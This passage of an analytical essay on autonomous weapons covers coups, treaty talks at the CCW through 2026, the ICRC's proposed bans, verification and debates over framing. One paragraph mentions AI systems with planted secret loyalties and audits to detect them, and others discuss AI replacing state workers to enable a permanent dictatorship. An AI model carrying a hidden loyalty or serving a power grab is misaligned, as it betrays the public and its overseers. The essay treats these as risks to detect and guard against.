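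Machines also need maintenance and supplies. People have to charge batteries, replace motors and make explosives, and only a few companies in a handful of countries can make the most advanced chips. A strike by technicians could disable a robot army, but more slowly than a mutiny would, and the plotters might need their weapons for only a few days. Dependence on workers is therefore a greater obstacle to a regime's long-term survival than to the coup itself, although a regime that faced unarmed crowds would use up far fewer drones than the armies in Ukraine. Robots that could mine, manufacture and repair without people would remove this obstacle, but they would be much harder to build than a drone that picks its own target.

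Defenders may also have autonomous weapons. These would help protect a state against a private group that builds its own forces, because the group would have to defeat the state's larger ones. They would offer little protection against a president or general who already commands them. Other countries would still have their own autonomous weapons, and nuclear weapons would make some of those countries very dangerous to conquer. A permanent dictatorship in one country would be terrible for its people but would not destroy humanity's potential. To do that, the regime would have to dominate the world, either alone or together with other regimes.

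Force alone has rarely been enough to govern. In March 1920 right-wing troops seized Berlin in the Kapp Putsch, and the elected German government fled. Senior civil servants refused to cooperate, and a general strike stopped trains and cut off electricity and water. The putsch collapsed within days, although nobody had defeated its soldiers in battle. Armed drones would have been no better than soldiers at running the railways. AI systems that could do the work of clerks and engineers might have saved the putsch, which is why Davidson and colleagues concentrate on a loyal AI workforce and not only on weapons.

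Given these objections, permanent rule through autonomous weapons alone is very unlikely. The weapons could still make a long dictatorship harder to overthrow, and the dictatorship could be permanent if general-purpose AI also replaced the people who run the economy and the state. Nobody has a defensible probability for that combination. An assessor who accepts it as possible should still take the weapons seriously, because a dictatorship that lasts for decades might have time to acquire the AI it needs to replace those people.

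The clearest warning sign would be a large state replacing most of the forces near its capital with machines under one office's command. Factories and power stations that ran for months without human workers would weaken the objection about supplies. Audits could provide evidence either way. One team could plant a secret loyalty in an AI system, and another could try to find it without being told what to look for. If the auditors usually failed, armed forces would have no good way of knowing whether their own software had a secret loyalty. Exercises in which troops had to defend a government with its AI switched off would test Steckler's doubts about a takeover by force. A government could start these exercises before buying any autonomous weapons.

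## Can autonomous weapons still be brought under control?

Governments can still restrict autonomous weapons, but some of the steps towards wide use are much harder to reverse than others.

| Step | Can governments undo it? | Had it happened by late 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Developers copy the software | Hardly at all, because nobody can find every copy | Yes, for software that recognises people and vehicles |
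| Companies build factories | Yes, by closing or converting them | Yes for cheap drones, though most still need an operator |
| Armed forces write the weapons into doctrine | Yes, with a new order | Partly: the United States is revising its policy and planning a new command |
| Forces come to depend on the weapons | Only slowly, by retraining people and buying other equipment | Yes for missile defence at sea, but not for choosing targets on land |

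Anyone can download programs that pick out people and vehicles, so a treaty could at most stop armies from fitting them to weapons. A government that wanted to give up autonomous weapons would find its dependence on them hardest to reverse. In Ukraine, jamming already cuts the radio links between drones and operators, which gives both armies a reason to use drones that don't need operators. An army that had dismissed its drone pilots and fought for years under heavy jamming could not easily return to remote control, as Collingridge's dilemma predicts.

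### From 2013 to the 2026 deadline

The campaign for a treaty began in April 2013, when a coalition of non-governmental groups launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. That November, the members of the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) agreed to discuss autonomous weapons. The convention has separate protocols on particular weapons, such as mines and blinding lasers, which made it a natural place for a new one. But its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

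States held informal meetings from 2014 and set up a Group of Governmental Experts, which first met in 2017. In 2019 they agreed that international humanitarian law, which protects civilians and limits how armies fight, applies fully to autonomous weapons, but they could not agree to write new law. Before the 2021 review conference, the British campaign group Article 36 argued in *ICRC calls for new legal rules on autonomous weapons* that states should either move directly to negotiations there or begin them independently, but states did neither.

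In October 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), Mirjana Spoljaric, asked states to conclude a binding treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026 (Global Issues, *UN and Red Cross call for restrictions on autonomous weapon systems*, 2023). That autumn, according to the ICRC, 164 states supported a resolution on these weapons that Austria introduced in the General Assembly.

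Negotiations had still not begun in August 2026, when Guterres and Spoljaric repeated their call. The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026) quotes their warning that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line", meaning machines targeting people autonomously.

In October the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved a resolution calling for negotiations. The vote was 163 to five, with nine abstentions, according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against, while China, Iran and Saudi Arabia were among those abstaining. The total in favour had hardly changed in three years, but the United States had voted for the 2023 resolution, which mainly asked for a report on states' views. The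 new resolution is not binding, but the vote shows that a large majority wants a treaty and that the opponents include the two states with the most nuclear weapons.

### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026 and stalled on its first day. Russia objected to letting observers, including the European Union and campaign groups, take part in the debate, which prevented the conference from adopting an agenda.

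Governments also disagreed about the goal. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiating rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). The ICRC and campaign groups wanted a one-year timetable for binding rules, while the United States proposed five years of work on a non-binding instrument.

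*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that a clear majority initially backed a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Magnus Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, so his view of the outcome is not neutral, but his account of how the wording changed is the most detailed.

- By Thursday evening, delegates had proposed "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument" as an alternative to "protocol".
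- On Friday afternoon, they discussed a "framework protocol" that would mostly restate existing law.
- At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the text proposed to negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions", but no longer settled whether it would be binding.
- By 3.30 a.m., "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

The head of the Russian delegation reportedly claimed to have no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. Løvold also blames the United States for weakening the text, and ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026) adds Israel to the states that resisted a binding instrument. The evidence against Russia is more specific, since Løvold attributes the last objections to its delegation alone. China's position is harder to classify because in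 2018 it said it supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but defined them so narrowly that few real weapons would qualify.

Under the agreement of 21 November, the expert group has two years to draft an instrument and recommend what legal force it should have. Russia had refused to accept the word "negotiations", so ABC Color overstates the agreement when it describes it as opening formal negotiations. A binding protocol would also need consensus at a later CCW meeting, where Russia or the United States could still block it.

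Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a significant achievement and said that a binding treaty was still possible, Anews reports. The ICRC called it a missed opportunity, and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate". Three days later, in a statement to the UN Security Council published by the ICRC, Spoljaric argued that no weapon should put the conduct of hostilities beyond human control. The agreement does leave a treaty possible, as Nakamitsu said, but it commits Russia and the United States to little beyond further meetings, which they had already attended for more than a decade.

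### What the proposed treaty would ban

The ICRC wants states to prohibit two kinds of autonomous weapon, unpredictable and anti-personnel, and restrict the rest. JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) explains that unpredictable weapons are those whose operators can't foresee the result of using force. One example would be a weapon that kept learning after its release and changed what it attacked. Anti-personnel weapons deliberately target people. For all other autonomous weapons, the ICRC would limit the types of target and the duration, area and scale of an attack. It would also keep them away from civilians and require a person who could supervise them and step in.

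Under these rules, a warship could keep its anti-missile guns, but an army could not use a drone that recognised people and attacked them, however accurate it was. The drone that hit the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia is a harder case. If its software looked only for objects such as fuel tanks, the ban on anti-personnel weapons would not cover it, and the victims' protection would depend on the restriction about civilians.

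The proposal would also guard against some routes to catastrophe better than others. Banning anti-personnel weapons would outlaw the swarms best suited to mass killing. Armed drone boats in a disputed strait would be restricted but not banned, and a rule keeping them away from civilians would not stop them from firing on each other. To reduce the risk of escalation, states would need further rules, such as one forbidding uncrewed boats from firing first without an order.

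A CCW protocol might do even less to prevent a seizure of power. The convention normally applies only to armed conflict and excludes riots and other internal disturbances. A ruler who turned armed drones on a demonstration would therefore probably not breach it, though human rights law would still apply. The drafters could give a new protocol a wider scope, like that of the landmine treaty, whose members promise never to use anti-personnel mines "under any circumstances".

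### Checking whether states comply

Inspectors can count chemical shells and watch workers destroy them, but they would learn little from counting drones, because a remotely piloted drone may look exactly like an autonomous one. An army might also make its whole stock of piloted drones autonomous with a software update.

Inspectors could check records of attacks. In 2013 the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed that armed forces keep a sealed record of each attack, including the operator's decision, and produce a short digital fingerprint of it. An international body could hold the fingerprint without learning anything about the attack. If investigators later had doubts about a strike, they could ask to see the record and compare it with the fingerprint, which would no longer match if the army had altered the record.

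If 2% of an army's recorded attacks had no human decision behind them, an inspector who checked 100 records at random would have an 87% chance of finding at least one of them. If the share was 0.1%, the chance would be only about 10%. Such checks could expose a regular practice but would probably miss an occasional breach. They would also miss any attack that the army never recorded, and they couldn't show whether an operator had thought about a target before approving it.

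Wreckage could reveal some unrecorded attacks, and it provided much of the evidence of autonomy in Zaporizhzhia. But investigators get this evidence only after an attack, and the accused government can dispute it. Preparations for killing on a global scale are easier to detect, because an attacker would have to build and store so many devices. The main weakness is that a state could legally build a large stock of piloted drones and convert them to autonomous weapons shortly before a war.

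States have sometimes accepted bans without inspections, including the CCW's protocol on blinding lasers and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. The laser protocol seems to have held, but the Soviet Union secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme in breach of the convention. Autonomous weapons are likely to be far more useful to armies than blinding lasers, so a treaty that relied on trust alone would be risky.

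### A treaty outside the CCW

Løvold concludes that states serious about a treaty will have to pursue it outside the CCW, and governments have done this before. In 1996 the CCW's members agreed only modest limits on landmines. Canada then invited willing governments to negotiate a complete ban, which they signed in December 1997. When a CCW conference in 2006 failed to agree to negotiate limits on cluster munitions, Norway organised separate talks that led to a ban in 2008.

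States could also use the General Assembly, which can adopt a treaty by majority vote. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty, and the Assembly approved it within days. If the 163 states that backed the October resolution also supported a treaty text, no opponent could prevent its adoption.

Opponents of a treaty on autonomous weapons could still refuse to join, as the United States, Russia and China have done with the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions. A treaty can still influence states that stay out. American forces, for example, hardly used anti-personnel mines in the two decades after the landmine treaty of 1997. But without the nuclear powers, a treaty on autonomous weapons would do more to protect civilians in smaller wars than to prevent a clash that could turn nuclear. A CCW agreement that included those powers and set real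 limits might do more to prevent such a clash than to protect those civilians. States can pursue both agreements, and the prospect of a stricter treaty elsewhere might make the CCW's members more willing to compromise.

### Whether the window is closing

Campaigners argue that governments have little time left. Euronews' *Russia stalls UN bid to regulate AI 'killer robots' as deadline looms* (2026) reports their warning that an "Oppenheimer moment" is approaching, and the Los Angeles Times describes calls to act before the weapons become too common to regulate easily. But according to Infobae's *El CICR reclama un tratado internacional sobre armas autónomas* (2026), Spoljaric pointed out that states had banned or limited chemical weapons, landmines and cluster munitions. Armies had used all three widely before the modern bans.

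| Weapon | Use before the ban | Ban | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explosives dropped from balloons | Very little | 1899, for five years | Several great powers declined to renew it, and aircraft bombed cities in the First World War |
| Blinding lasers | No wide use | 1995 | Armies developed lasers that dazzle temporarily instead |
| Chemical weapons | Massive use in the First World War | 1925 (use), 1993 (possession) | Members destroyed all declared stocks by 2023, but Syria used chemical weapons after joining |
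| Anti-personnel landmines | Very wide | 1997 | Members destroyed more than 55 million mines, but five states have left |
| Cluster munitions | Wide | 2008 | Most members have kept to it, but Lithuania has left |

Since late bans can work and early ones can fail, a weapon's military value seems to matter more than timing. Governments gave up blinding lasers because they could fight well without them, but refused to give up bombing once aircraft had made it useful. Autonomous weapons look more like aircraft in this respect, which is a reason to doubt that states would accept a total ban. The ICRC's proposal has a better chance because it lets armies keep systems such as missile defences. But armies may also be reluctant to give up weapons that can find soldiers, who are among the main targets in any war.

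The proposed ban on anti-personnel weapons might still come before those weapons are in use. Experts said in August that there had been no confirmed use of fully autonomous weapons to target people directly (Al-Monitor, 2026). They must have meant newer systems, since landmines have attacked people without an operator for generations. The petrol station attack suggests that little time remains, because a developer could adapt a drone that looks for objects to look for people.

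Recent withdrawals from the landmine treaty show that governments can also lose control they have gained over a weapon. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland left between December 2025 and February 2026 because they feared an attack by Russia, which had never joined. Ukraine has said it is suspending its obligations. More than 150 states remain in the treaty, but those that left were the most exposed to a powerful neighbour outside it. A treaty on autonomous weapons without Russia would put them in the same position.

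On this record, autonomous weapons have more than one point of no return. Governments can no longer keep the software out of circulation. They may have only a few years to ban anti-personnel systems before armies use them widely. They have longer to prevent arsenals of hundreds of millions of devices. They can also prevent armies from becoming fully dependent on autonomous weapons for as long as those armies still train people to do the same work.

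The chance of a treaty can shrink gradually, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose that governments try to agree on one every two years, that the first attempt has a 20% chance of success, and that each later attempt has three-quarters of the previous one's chance. The probability that they ever agree is about 57% at the start, 47% after one failure and 18% after five, so each failure makes a treaty less likely without ruling it out. The chances could also rise, as they did when the use of gas in the First World War led to the ban of 1925. Governments should not count on a massacre to revive the talks, but those that missed the 2026 deadline still have good reason to try again.

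### Existential danger or civilians killed now

People who want limits on autonomous weapons make two kinds of argument, an existential one and a humanitarian one about harm to particular people. According to the Los Angeles Times, Pope Leo XIV and some humanitarian groups have presented the issue as existential. On the humanitarian side, Guterres and Spoljaric warned in their August statement, published by the ICRC, of lives lost and of a world where it is harder to hold anyone responsible for errors and breaches of the law. An ICRC expert quoted by JURIST objected that anti-personnel weapons reduce human life to data and machine operations.

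Talk of existential risk can attract politicians who would otherwise leave the subject to weapons lawyers. It also draws attention to escalation and the seizure of power, which civilian casualty counts don't measure. But it can make three deaths at a petrol station seem trivial, and it lets governments treat the problem as distant. Campaigners are also easier to rebut if they imply that today's drones could kill a tenth of humanity. The landmine campaign, by contrast, succeeded largely through the testimony of people who had lost limbs.

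American officials have long argued that autonomy could make attacks more accurate and spare civilians. If they are right, the humanitarian case based on civilian deaths becomes weaker, although the objection to letting a machine decide to kill someone remains. More accurate weapons could still start a war by mistake or help a ruler crush opposition. Civilian deaths are therefore the better argument for banning anti-personnel autonomous weapons and keeping the rest away from towns. The danger of nuclear war better supports limits on how nuclear rivals use armed drones near each other.

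### Doubts among people who worry about AI

Some people who take the dangers of advanced AI seriously doubt that a treaty on autonomous weapons would do much good. They think a rule that keeps a human in the loop could be empty, because it would allow someone to press "confirm" every time without understanding the decision. International rules also have to be simple and hard to evade, but the line between autonomous and other weapons is complicated and easy to get around. These sceptics fear that a bad treaty would use up goodwill that governments will need for more important agreements on AI. They also doubt that it would be good practice for those agreements, since the first very powerful AI may come from companies doing science or selling services rather than from a weapons programme.

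Supporters of a treaty reply that the supply of goodwill may not be fixed, because one agreement can create habits and institutions that make the next one easier. They also point out that armed forces will have some policy on these weapons anyway, so a treaty should be compared with the policies they would adopt without one. A country may refuse to restrain itself alone but accept a limit that also binds its rivals. If a badly designed treaty would do modest harm while an unrestricted arms race could end in catastrophe, it is worth accepting some risk of a bad treaty.

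The objection to relying on a human in the loop is strong against any treaty that requires only a person's approval. It is weaker against the ICRC's proposal, which would ban weapons that target people and limit the area and duration of use for the rest, because those rules don't depend on how carefully a person approves each attack. Neither side has good evidence about goodwill. The CCW talks have been poor practice for regulating advanced AI, since after more than a decade one government could still veto the word "negotiate". Diplomats who want rules for advanced AI could choose a forum that can decide by majority vote.
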